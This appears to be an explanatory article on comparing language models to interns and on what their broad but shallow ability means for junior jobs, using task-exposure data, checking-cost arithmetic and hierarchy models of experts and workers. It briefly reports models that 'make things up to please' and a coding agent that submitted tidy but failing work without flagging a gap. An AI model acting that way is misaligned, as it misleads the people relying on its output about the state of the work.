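# Language models as interns, and what their broad but shallow ability means for junior jobs

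## What it means to call a language model an intern

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and can then write, summarise, translate or program on request. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who advise on using these models often compare them to interns, the students and recent graduates who spend a few months in an organisation doing small tasks under an experienced person's direction. The comparison began as advice to users but now also appears in arguments about jobs, because an employer who can use a model as a cheap and tireless intern may see less reason to hire junior workers, meaning people early in their careers in posts that need little experience.

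### Where the comparison comes from

In May 2023, Ethan Mollick wrote in *On-boarding your AI Intern* that several billion people had just acquired free interns. Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, called them "weird, somewhat alien interns" that work extremely fast and are liable to make things up to please. In a footnote, he described this as "a very loose analogy" that offers guidance on how to work with AI.

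Mollick advised users to try the model on every part of their job and sort their tasks into four groups. They keep the first group for themselves. They delegate the second and review the results; these are usually dull, time-consuming tasks of low importance. In the third, person and model pass the work back and forth. They hand over the fourth without checking, and in 2023 Mollick expected this group to be very small. He also advised users to tell the model at the start what its role is, who the audience is and what limits apply. When it makes a mistake, they should point it out and ask again. They should not rely on the model's own description of its abilities. Mollick guessed that finding its weak points takes at least five to ten hours of practice on real work.

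The comparison of software to interns is older than chatbots. In *Ways to think about machine learning*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2018) wrote that machine learning gives a company "infinite interns", though Evans thought the software of the day matched a ten-year-old, perhaps a fifteen-year-old, and might never reach the level of an intern. Evans was emphasising volume, and later wrote in *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment* (2022) that an intern can hear that a customer on the phone is angry, but no intern can listen to a hundred million calls. Each system Evans described did only one job, just as a washing machine can't wash dishes. Mollick had in mind a program that would draft an email, write code and analyse a spreadsheet in the same afternoon.

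### Three claims in one word

Calling a language model an intern implies that it can attempt many kinds of work, that it does that work at a beginner's level, and that someone has to supervise it. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

The claim about range is odd because it does not describe interns. A student who spends the summer at an architect's office learns something about architecture and nothing about payroll. In July 2025, *My Perfunctory Intern*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, listed ways in which ChatGPT resembled a human intern, including rambling answers, ignored instructions and code that improved when someone went through it line by line. The blogger gave breadth and speed as the reasons to use the software despite these similarities.

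*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scale, devised by Morris and colleagues, that can help define "beginner's level." An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person, a "Competent" one performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one performs at the 90th. A new office recruit is probably between Emerging and Competent.

Needing supervision is also different from being inexperienced. A surgeon with thirty years' experience still has a colleague count the swabs, and a veteran consultant still needs a briefing on a new client. So a model might no longer count as a beginner and still need direction and checks. Mollick held roughly this view by November 2024, when he wrote in *Getting started with AI* that the latest models were much better than any intern but still needed clear instructions.

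### Breadth and depth

Breadth is the number of fields in which a worker or model can do useful work. Depth is how hard, long or loosely specified a task in one field can be before the worker or model needs help.

An office might have a payroll specialist and a temp. The specialist can resolve a three-year dispute with the tax authority after a one-line request, but cannot write a press release or repair a spreadsheet macro. The temp can take minutes, draft a letter, tidy a spreadsheet and translate a short email, but gets stuck on anything that takes longer than an afternoon. A bookkeeping course would deepen the temp's skill in a field they already cover, while a web design course would add a new field without deepening the others.

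Researchers who test AI systems draw much the same distinction. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) separates an educated adult's versatility from their proficiency. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for AI agents that operate a computer, separately scores how independently an agent can work and how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests both the breadth and the depth of models' ability. It collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. On 220 of them, other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. The scores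 of these 2025 models are out of date, but giving a model longer tasks or vaguer instructions is still a good way to find out how deep its ability goes.

### Jobs are bundles of tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks, each a single piece of work. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database lists 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about twenty tasks per occupation.

Suppose a junior in an accounts team matches invoices to payments, drafts reminder letters, phones late payers and takes notes at the month-end meeting. If a language model takes over the letters, the employer may fill the free time with more phone calls, or may merge what is left of two such posts into one. The outcome depends partly on how easily the tasks can be separated. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks". In their model, a weak bundle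 lets the employer hand one task to AI and narrow the human job, while in a strong bundle AI improves the work but the person stays. However, Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, describes a case in which bundling can protect the top job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. For example, a senior accountant who can get the reminder letters from a language model may keep the whole job and no longer need the assistant.

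AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, gives the example that AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom, so teachers are less exposed than people who can do their entire job remotely. The usual test, from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, is whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. *Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses the same test. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system can save that much time on its own, one half if it would need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

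If the accounts junior spends 40% of the week on letters (scored 1), 30% updating records inside the firm's own system (scored 0.5) and 30% on calls and meetings (scored 0), the job's exposure is 0.40 + 0.15, or 0.55. The score of 0.5 is a convention. The job's exposure would be 0.40 if tasks that need software nobody has built yet counted for nothing, and 0.70 if they counted fully. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the right weight can't be determined from data, although the choice changes how many workers count as exposed.

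Much of the research on AI and employment still uses the 2023 scores, which have other weaknesses. Lund, Euyang and colleagues note in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that the scores describe what a model from early 2023 could do with a list of American job tasks. When other researchers used three newer models to apply the same rules, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 depending on the model.

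Exposure also doesn't predict job losses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) explains that a high exposure score doesn't show whether a firm will buy the technology, which tasks it will hand over, or whether it will dismiss anyone as a result. For example, authorising drug refills in pharmacies counts as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for it.

The effect of adopting AI on workers depends on whether it substitutes for them or complements them. AI substitutes for workers when it lowers demand for their labour, as when a law firm gives routine contracts to a model and recruits fewer trainees. It complements them when it raises demand, as when cheaper contracts bring in so many new clients that the firm needs more trainees. The same software can do both inside one firm, replacing the person who drafts contracts and making the person who negotiates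 them more valuable.

### What a beginner knows

Codified knowledge, such as the rate of sales tax on a restaurant meal, is written down and can be taught from texts. People learn tacit knowledge through practice and seldom write it down. An example is a sense of which client will take a reminder letter as an insult. The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." His example was driving, a skill that theory about the motorcar cannot replace. The economist David Autor took up Polanyi's remark in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014).

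New graduates have much codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge, and language models learn from text, which is codified knowledge. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) formally models an economy in which schooling and AI both supply codified knowledge and are perfect substitutes as sources of it. Production combines codified knowledge with practical knowledge, and the two are complements, so a larger share of output goes to practical knowledge as codified knowledge becomes more plentiful. In this model, AI makes what graduates learned in school less scarce and the experience of senior workers more valuable. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, particularly that AI supplies no practical knowledge.

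A model that lacks tacit knowledge can also make mistakes without showing any sign that something is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself, working on a program whose parts depended on an unwritten agreement that appeared neither in the request nor in the code the agent could search. The agent submitted tidy work, gave no sign of a gap, and failed every test. A human newcomer might have made the same mistake, but would have been sitting near people who knew the rule. Ide, in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), argues that people acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside more experienced colleagues, so the tasks a firm gives its juniors are also how it trains them.

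### The cost of checking

Checking cost is the time and money a person spends making sure that a piece of work is right, such as the half hour a manager takes to compare a draft report with its sources. It often determines whether delegating is worthwhile. *Management as AI superpower* (Mollick, 2026) describes the trade-off with three quantities: how long the task takes by hand (H), how long it takes to request, wait for and check the model's version (P), and the probability that this version is good enough (p). If the user tries the model once and redoes failures by hand, the expected time is P + (1 − p)H, which is less than H only when p is greater than P/H. For a one-hour task with a P of half an hour, the model has to succeed in more than half of attempts for the user to save time on average. At an 80% success rate, the user spends an average of 42 minutes instead of 60.

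In the GDPval study, tasks took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361 on average, while reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times faster than the experts, but the speed-up fell to 1.12 times once Patwardhan and colleagues counted the time experts would spend reviewing the versions and redoing the 61% that were not judged better than an expert's. With the older GPT-4o, experts would have been quicker working alone. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone would limit GPT-5's speed-up to 3.6 times, even if every answer were perfect.

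These calculations compare a model with an expert who works alone, without review. An intern's drafts also need review, so having to check a model's output is a strong reason not to replace an expert with one, but a much weaker reason not to replace a beginner.

People can skip checking the model's work. Lijo imagines two analysts who give a model the same ninety-minute brief. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft unchecked because it looks good and finishes in six minutes, leaving the errors for somebody else to find.

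In Lijo's model, when to stop checking a language model's drafts depends as much on the stakes as on the software. If checking a draft takes five minutes on average, and an error takes ten minutes to repair when caught but 600 minutes to sort out when missed, checking saves time until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5 divided by 590). Establishing with 95% confidence that a language model is that reliable would require checking 352 drafts and finding no errors. A language model that gets 98 drafts in 100 right is more reliable than most beginners, but its 2% error rate is above this threshold, so it still needs a supervisor.

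### Four views of the intern

Some people largely accept the comparison and see a model as a beginner with broad ability whose work people must keep directing and checking. Others expect models to replace junior staff first, because junior jobs contain the tasks that are easiest to hand over. A more hopeful group argues that models make junior staff worth hiring, since a beginner with a model can do work that used to require experience. Still others think "intern" is already the wrong word because models are advancing beyond junior work. These groups disagree about which tasks employers hand over to models, whether AI explains the recent fall in young people's employment, and where experienced workers will come from if beginners no longer get the work that trains them.

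## The view that a model is a broad beginner who needs supervision

People who accept the intern comparison can point to Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,106 employed American adults and describes AI as "a versatile but usually not self-sufficient workplace tool". Respondents used AI for all ten kinds of work in the survey, from keeping records to designing software, but it usually did only part of the task.

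No human beginner has such broad ability, but a model can still get stuck on a task that a second-year employee would finish. This is because of how people and models acquire skills, and who pays for the learning.

### Why people specialise

Few people learn all of bookkeeping, contract law, web design and Portuguese, because each takes years to learn and pays only while they are using it. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) treats specialisation as a balance between the gains from concentrating on fewer tasks and the cost of coordinating more people. Specialists get better at their tasks because they practise more, and because constant use makes a skill worth investing in. A surgeon who operates every day is more productive than a doctor who operates occasionally. But as each person's work narrows, a product requires more people, and coordinating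 them costs more.

In Becker and Murphy's model, a team of n people divides the tasks equally. Net output per person is B(H, n) − C(n), where B is each person's output before coordination costs, H is general knowledge and C is the coordination cost per person. The team should grow until one more member would add as much to C as to B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 10√n and C is n. The best team then has 25 members, who each cover 4% of the tasks and produce a net 25 units, compared with 9 for someone working alone. If C rises to 2.5n, the best team shrinks to four members, who each cover 25% of the tasks.

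Both forces affect how far doctors specialise. Most paediatricians treat many childhood diseases rather than one, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would otherwise have to visit several specialists to find out. But as medical knowledge grew, specialising became more worthwhile. Becker and Murphy estimate that no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians by the time they wrote.

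The economist Benjamin Jones described a similar pressure in 2009 as the "burden of knowledge". Each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, so inventors study longer or master a narrower area and work in teams. Jones found that inventors' age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork all increased over time.

No person has a language model's range, because learning so many fields would take too long. If it takes two years to reach a beginner's competence in one field, 20 fields would take 40 years. That is a whole working life, and by the end the knowledge from the first field would be 38 years old. Someone who needed only one year per field would still spend 20 years studying.

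### Why copying makes breadth cheap

Training a language model is also expensive, but the developer pays for it once and can then run as many copies as its computers can handle. Epoch AI calls this "train-once-deploy-many" and argues that it justifies spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend training one person.

Suppose it takes a worker two years to learn a field, at a cost of $100,000 in fees and lost wages. Teaching one worker 20 fields would cost $2 million, and teaching 1,000 workers would cost $2 billion, because each has to learn everything separately. A developer that spent the same $2 billion on a model with 100 million users would need to recover only $20 from each, plus the cost of running it. These figures are invented, but the cost per person is lower because the model is trained once and then copied.

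Being able to copy a model also changes which fields are worth teaching it. A payroll clerk who needs to read a Polish document twice a year won't study Polish, but a developer with thousands of such clerks among its users has good reason to teach it to a model. Epoch AI generalizes this in a formula where output is proportional to I × T^c. Here I is the computing power that runs the copies, T is the computing power that trained the model, and c is roughly 1, with much uncertainty. Doubling I doubles output because there are twice as many copies. If c is 1, doubling T as well quadruples output because every copy is also better. Epoch AI expects this relationship to hold only within a limited range.

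The limits on a model's depth must come largely from something other than its breadth. A person who spends a year learning web design has less time to learn tax, and models can show a similar trade-off. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) reports that BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained mainly on financial text, was more accurate than the general-purpose GPT-3 on financial tasks but less effective outside finance. It also reports that GPT-4, a larger and more complex general model, later outperformed BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks while keeping its range. A developer with a fixed budget may have to choose between breadth and accuracy, but one who spends more can increase both.

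### What breadth is worth to an employer

Breadth is most useful for small jobs outside a worker's own field. Suppose a spreadsheet macro breaks at a six-person firm. A specialist could fix it in 30 minutes, but finding the specialist, explaining the problem and paying the invoice would take someone at the firm another 90 minutes. If an employee can fix and test it with a language model in an hour, the firm saves time even though the specialist works twice as fast. The employee also doesn't need to know what kind of specialist to look for, which was the difficulty for the parents in Becker and Murphy's example.

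*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this choice by drawing each task as a rectangle whose height is the skill it requires and whose width is the time it takes. When AI does a run of tasks, the worker needs only enough skill to verify the final result, and checking many tasks takes less time than doing them. One person can then cover more tasks and avoid hand-offs between specialists. But AI can also reduce the skill and time that hand-offs take, which favours keeping the specialists. Whether workers become generalists therefore depends on how much skill and time AI removes from the tasks and how much coordination remains.

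Many people use models for work outside their field. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users in eight groups of occupations. Most messages (61.5%) were about work common to many jobs, such as writing emails. Of the rest, 43.5% were about tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. For example, calculating financial data was among the three most common finance tasks in each of the seven groups outside finance.

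If people turn to models when they have no specialist nearby, such messages should be more common in small workplaces. Among users in the middle half by message volume, these messages made up 18.9% of work messages in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts and 16.3% in those with more than 100. The difference is small, and Chin and Richmond found no steady trend among the heaviest users. Their data also cover only what people asked for, so a salesperson who asked for help with a contract may still have sent the result to a lawyer.

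Freelance work offers better evidence of specialists who were never hired. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares the two companies' records. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations in the sample but about 1.3% of Upwork job posts. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall, while video and animation, which people seldom used ChatGPT for, gained share. In 43 of 63 categories of work, heavy ChatGPT use accompanied a falling share of posts or light use accompanied a rising one. The two sets of records don't follow the same people, so they can't show that a given client replaced a freelancer with ChatGPT. But they suggest that clients now do more small writing jobs themselves and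 still pay for finished work that requires specialised tools.

A model's breadth is most valuable in fields where the user knows least, but those are also the fields where the user is least able to check the work. An accountant can spot a wrong tax rate in a model's draft but may not notice that a privacy notice omits something the law requires. Chin and Richmond therefore expect that workers may need training to evaluate AI-assisted work outside their own expertise. For an employer, the saving is safest where anyone can see whether the result works, as with the repaired macro.

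### Why depth runs out

The description of language models as "broad but shallow" is older than ChatGPT. In The India Forum's *Broad and Shallow AI* (2022), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati contrasted them with Deep Blue and AlphaGo, the programs that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and Lee Sedol at Go. Each was superhuman at its own game and useless at any other task. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could continue any text plausibly, but nothing in its design guaranteed accuracy. It had learned to imitate text one word at a time, without a separate model of the task.

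That explanation has aged, because developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers. Other causes have lasted longer.

One reason given for supervising a model is that it lacks tacit knowledge. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, that people learn by actively seeking information and intervening in the world, while a language model learns mainly from text. Mitchell accepts that text contains a great deal about the physical and social worlds. For example, thousands of bookkeepers have complained online about awkward clients, even if they never wrote a manual on the subject. But a rule that only six people in one office know is much less likely to appear in text.

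A model also starts without information about the particular firm, including what the firm has written down. It can explain sales tax but has no record that one client always pays late in August. Jessy Lin, a founder of the AI memory company Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that the bottleneck is now understanding new and changing contexts, not raw intelligence. Engram works on this problem and so has an interest in stressing it, but the problem is real. It is also the easiest of these limits to reduce. Dwarkesh Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that an AI system can read a company's entire Slack, its internal message archive, in minutes. An intern would need weeks to do the same. The model's speed helps only if the firm grants access and someone has written the answer down.

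Developers can add depth by training models on particular skills. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that create practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or do financial modelling in Excel. Patel sees this as a sign of weakness, since a system that learned as people do could pick up such skills at work. But a trained model can be copied, which spreads the cost of training across its users, so developers can afford to teach a skill that millions of people need but not the approval rules of one regional builders' merchant. Models will therefore probably become deep first in tasks that many firms share and remain shallow for longer in tasks specific to one firm.

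Uneven ability is another kind of limit, and it makes the others hard to see. Mitchell cites a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, whatever the size of the five. All the models in the study did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Those models are now old, but the example illustrates a kind of failure in which a system solves one problem and fails at another that looks the same to a person.

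Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means applying what one has learned to new cases. Supervisors rely on this ability when they stop checking someone's work.

Suppose an intern is equally likely to be good at spreadsheets, getting 95% right, or poor at them, getting 50% right. Before seeing any work, the supervisor should expect a 72.5% success rate. After five correct spreadsheets, the intern is very probably good, and the expected success rate for the sixth is about 93%. Now suppose a model also gets 72.5% of spreadsheets right, but success with one kind doesn't predict success with another. After five correct spreadsheets of other kinds, the expected success rate for a new kind is still 72.5%. Real models lie between these extremes, but the less one success predicts another,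 the longer the supervisor has to keep checking.

### What the supervisor supplies

A supervisor fills these gaps by telling the model about the August client, giving it access to the right files, and noticing when the sixth spreadsheet is wrong. In a survey by Epoch AI, workers used 66% of AI outputs either unchanged or with minor edits, but only 6% were used unchanged. Another 5% needed major reworking or had to be mostly redone. This looks like the light but frequent correction that a competent junior's drafts receive, although workers who made few edits may have missed errors.

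Some supervision happens where the user doesn't see it. Hasan and colleagues describe Debrief, a tool at the bank Morgan Stanley that produces a meeting summary, a draft follow-up email and updated client records about forty seconds after an adviser's meeting. The same work used to take thirty minutes. The bank supports the tool with controlled data, procedures for managing the risk of errors, and an oversight group drawn from several disciplines. Hasan and colleagues argue that a simple chat interface moves complexity from the user to other parts of the organisation. So an employer who counts only the half hour an adviser saves will underestimate the cost of supervising the model.

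Some of the effort spent supervising a human intern reduces the supervision needed later. The supervisor explains once that a client dislikes phone calls, and the intern remembers. The main dispute about comparing models to interns is now whether the same is true of models.

### Whether models learn on the job

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The weights don't change in ordinary use. A user can correct a mistake, and the model can use the correction for the rest of the session, but the next session starts from the same weights.

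Patel based an objection on this in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). After spending more than a hundred hours trying to build tools from language models, Patel rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts, choosing clips to post online and helping to write essays. These are short, self-contained language tasks, which ought to suit a language model. The podcast's human editors had become extremely good because they noticed many small things about the audience and Patel's taste. The models' first few paragraphs of an essay would be bad, and their suggestions improved after Patel rewrote one and showed them the result, but the improvement was gone by the next session.

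Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and is sent away. The teacher writes detailed notes on what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

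The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has also used the intern as a standard. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes him as saying in October 2025 that an agent should be like "an employee or an intern that you would hire", and that agents could not yet do such work. Mollick had used the word "intern" to describe what people already had, while Karpathy used it for something developers had yet to build.

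The usual reply is that a model can learn without changing its weights if it has enough to read. Everything it can consult at once, including the user's request, earlier messages and any documents, must fit in its context window. Developers measure this window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A firm can put a style guide and standing instructions in the window. The model can also save notes at the end of a session and read them at the start of the next.

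Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended this approach on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described learning within the context window as like human learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He added that the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did not list its unfamiliarity with their company's code among their main complaints. An engineer might need six months to get to know a large program, while the model reads the code and starts work. Amodei has a commercial interest in this view because Anthropic sells Claude Code, but the mechanism he describes is clear enough.

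Patel answered that programming is a special case because the code serves as a memory. Most jobs have nothing similar. Amodei replied that Patel had conceded the main point, because if reading the code gives the model what an engineer learns on the job, learning can happen in the context window. Both can be right, because jobs differ in how much of their context is written down. Programmers write down far more of theirs than video editors do.

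The size of the window also limits how much of a job the model can draw on at once. If a junior's working day produces 30,000 tokens of emails, drafts, corrections and meeting transcripts worth keeping, a window of a million tokens would hold about 33 working days. Six months, or about 125 working days, would need 3.75 million tokens. Amodei regards lengthening the window as an engineering problem, because the system has to keep all that material in memory while it runs, and quality can fall when a developer offers a longer window than the one used in training.

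Summaries take up less room but lose detail. Patel found that Claude Code sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. A better note would have prevented that mistake, but it is harder to see what note would convey an editor's sense of when a joke has gone on too long.

A more ambitious reply is to update the model's weights from experience. Commenting on Patel's post, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earned a good score. On this view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same lesson. Greenblatt considered both to be differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought that fairly simple extra training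 would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use feature. He also pointed out that on many tasks something other than the lack of on-the-job learning was holding models back.

Another commenter, who had worked on the AI 2027 scenario, described a gradual path in which developers retrain a model on recent work, first weekly and later daily. Estimates of when models will learn the way people do have varied widely. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of solving the problem within one or two years.

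### How far the reply holds in 2026

Notes and long context windows have not settled the dispute. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* suggests that models may hold more raw knowledge than 100,000 people combined, but calls their inability to learn continually one of the biggest remaining problems. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still doubted that AI systems could do whole jobs as well as people if they had to rely on text files written from one session to the next.

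The reply is strongest where the work leaves a full written record and the result is easy to test. A model can read a program's history, a contract and all its amendments, or three years of ledgers, and may immediately answer questions about them better than an intern could after a month. The reply is weaker where the lesson is a matter of taste, or where nobody records the reasons for decisions. An employer can get some of this into writing by transcribing meetings and asking staff to explain their corrections, but this takes staff time, and somebody has to remove outdated instructions.

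Unlike interns, models also improve when the developer releases a new one. In June 2025 Patel scored them at five out of ten on a group of podcasting tasks. By February 2026 the score for choosing clips was perhaps seven. These are one user's rough impressions, but any such gain did not come from Patel's corrections. For common tasks, waiting for the next release may do more good than careful feedback. Waiting helps much less when the difficulty is meeting one client's preferences, because a new model will lack that information too.

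Patel's objection also weakens the comparison with a permanent junior more than the comparison with an intern. An intern who stays for ten weeks spends several of them learning how the office works, then leaves a handover note for the next one. Patel's line of saxophone students works in much the same way, though a model is like a student who has already read every book on music. A firm that wants a summer's worth of drafts loses little if its helper never learns more than the handover note contains, leaving aside the intern's value as a future employee. But if the firm wants someone who will need less correction in the second year than in the first, it has to maintain the model's notes itself, and those notes can include only what its staff can put into words.

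## The view that models replace junior staff first

Some economists expect language models to replace junior staff before anyone else. They accept that models do a beginner's work and need a supervisor, but firms already pay junior staff to do that kind of work under supervision. These economists expect many employers to conclude that they can use a model instead. For example, a firm that needs a summer intern only to write drafts may decide not to hire one.

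### How the argument runs

In many offices, seniors decide what needs doing and juniors do most of it. At an accounting firm, a partner agrees the scope of an audit with the client, trainees check invoices and draft the working papers, and the partner deals with whatever the trainees can't resolve. A language model can draft working papers when someone tells it what to draft, so it competes with the trainees and not with the partner, who gains a cheaper source of drafts. If AI has this effect across the economy, the result is seniority-biased change, a fall in demand for junior workers relative to experienced ones.

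A model's breadth threatens juniors in more departments, because the same model can write drafts for both audit and marketing. Senior staff are still needed because the model's depth is limited. Hasan and colleagues expect the falling cost of "generalist cognition" to reduce the value of routine writing and customer service and to make oversight more important. They cite the payments company Klarna, whose chatbot handled 2.3 million customer chats in one month of 2024, about as many as 700 human agents would have.

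Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, predicts in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) that "AI takes over routine workers first" but eventually helps them. His evidence includes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer people.

### How many workers one expert can support

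The usual formal version of the argument starts from Garicano's (2000) model of organisations. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, explain this form of organisation as a way to save on learning. Teaching everyone to solve rare problems would be wasteful, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert, and the firm organises itself around the expert's limited time.

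Suppose each worker takes on one problem a week and solves a share p of them without help. The expert spends a fraction h of a week on each of the others. A team of n workers then takes up n × h × (1 − p) of the expert's week, and the expert is fully occupied when this equals one. The largest team that one expert can support is therefore

n = 1/(h(1 − p)).

If each request for help takes the expert one day of a five-day week (h = 0.2) and workers solve 70% of problems alone, the expert can support 16.7 workers. If they solve 80% alone, the expert can support 25. The team can be 50% larger because each worker asks for help a third less often.

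Replacing juniors can look attractive. If juniors solve 70% of problems and a language model solves 80%, an expert who switches to models gets 25 problems solved a week instead of 16.7, and the firm saves the juniors' wages.

### When the expert has to check everything

The formula assumes that workers know when they are stuck. As Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg put it in a footnote, someone who can't solve a problem knows only that she doesn't know the solution. That is enough for her to ask for help. A language model may instead return a wrong answer that looks finished, as the coding agent in *PRAXIS* did.

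If the expert has to check every output, and each check takes a fraction v of a week, the formula becomes

n = 1/(v + h(1 − p)).

If each check takes half a day (v = 0.1) and p = 0.8, one expert can support only 7.1 models working at a junior's pace. Even if the models were always right, an expert who kept checking them could support only ten. For one expert to support as many models as the 16.7 juniors, with p still at 0.8, each check could take only 0.02 of a week, or about 48 minutes.

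However, this comparison favors the juniors because it assumes that they flag all their own failures. If the expert has to check all their work too, the number of juniors falls from 16.7 to 6.25, which is fewer than the number of models.

A team's cost also depends on its mix of experts, juniors and models, not just its size. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert costs $4,000 a week, a junior $1,200 and a model $40. When juniors flag their failures, each problem costs $1,440, made up of $1,200 for the junior and $240 for the expert's help. With a model, the expert's time costs $560 because the expert has to check the model's work, but the total is $600. The firm would save money by hiring more experts and no juniors, unless an expert cost more than $14,500 a week.

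A firm that can't find more experts is limited by how many problems each one can get solved, which is 16.7 a week with juniors but only 7.1 with models. On the same figures, the firm earns more by keeping the juniors if each solved problem brings in more than $2,070. The time experts spend checking therefore protects junior jobs most where experts are scarce and the work is valuable.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this protection will weaken. It describes firms in which one very capable expert directs many AI agents, which complete easily checked tasks on their own, while other experts audit the results. An expert can already oversee more models by checking only a sample of their outputs. With the numbers above, checking one output in five would let the expert oversee about 36 models instead of 7.1, but 16% of all outputs would contain undetected errors. That error rate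 might be acceptable for tagging photographs but not for tax returns.

### AI that works alone and AI that only assists

The formula describes only one team, but if many firms adopt AI at once, wages change and people move between jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to Garicano's model to study these effects. In this version, people differ in the share of problems they can solve. Those who know less become workers, and those who know more become "solvers", who help with the problems workers can't handle. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and firms can rent as many as the available computing power can run.

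The results depend on whether the AI is autonomous and how much knowledge it has. Autonomous AI can do a worker's job or a solver's, while non-autonomous AI can only advise a person who is doing the work. Basic AI has the same level of knowledge as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and advanced AI has the same level as someone who was a solver.

The table shows how pay changes at the two ends of the scale. The figures follow from the paper's equations, with the settings Ide and Talamàs use for their graphs: knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and each request for help takes a solver half as long as a worker spends on a problem. Pay of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

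| | Pay of someone who can solve no problems alone | Pay of someone who can solve every problem |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% of problems (basic) | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% (advanced) | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Non-autonomous AI that solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Non-autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI has the effect that people worried about junior jobs expect. The most knowledgeable solvers stop helping people and supervise AI agents instead, and some of the better workers become solvers. The remaining workers get less knowledgeable help, so they get less done. In this example, the person helping the least knowledgeable workers could solve 76% of problems before AI and only 53% afterwards. Pay also falls, from 0.58 to 0.43, for people who know exactly as much as the AI, because firms can rent the AI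 instead.

Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks, which found that junior analysts had become more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the analysts used to work on. They also cite a survey of merger lawyers, which found that AI had taken over document review and juniors had moved on to advising clients. Both cases fit their model, in which basic AI moves some workers up and leaves the others with worse support.

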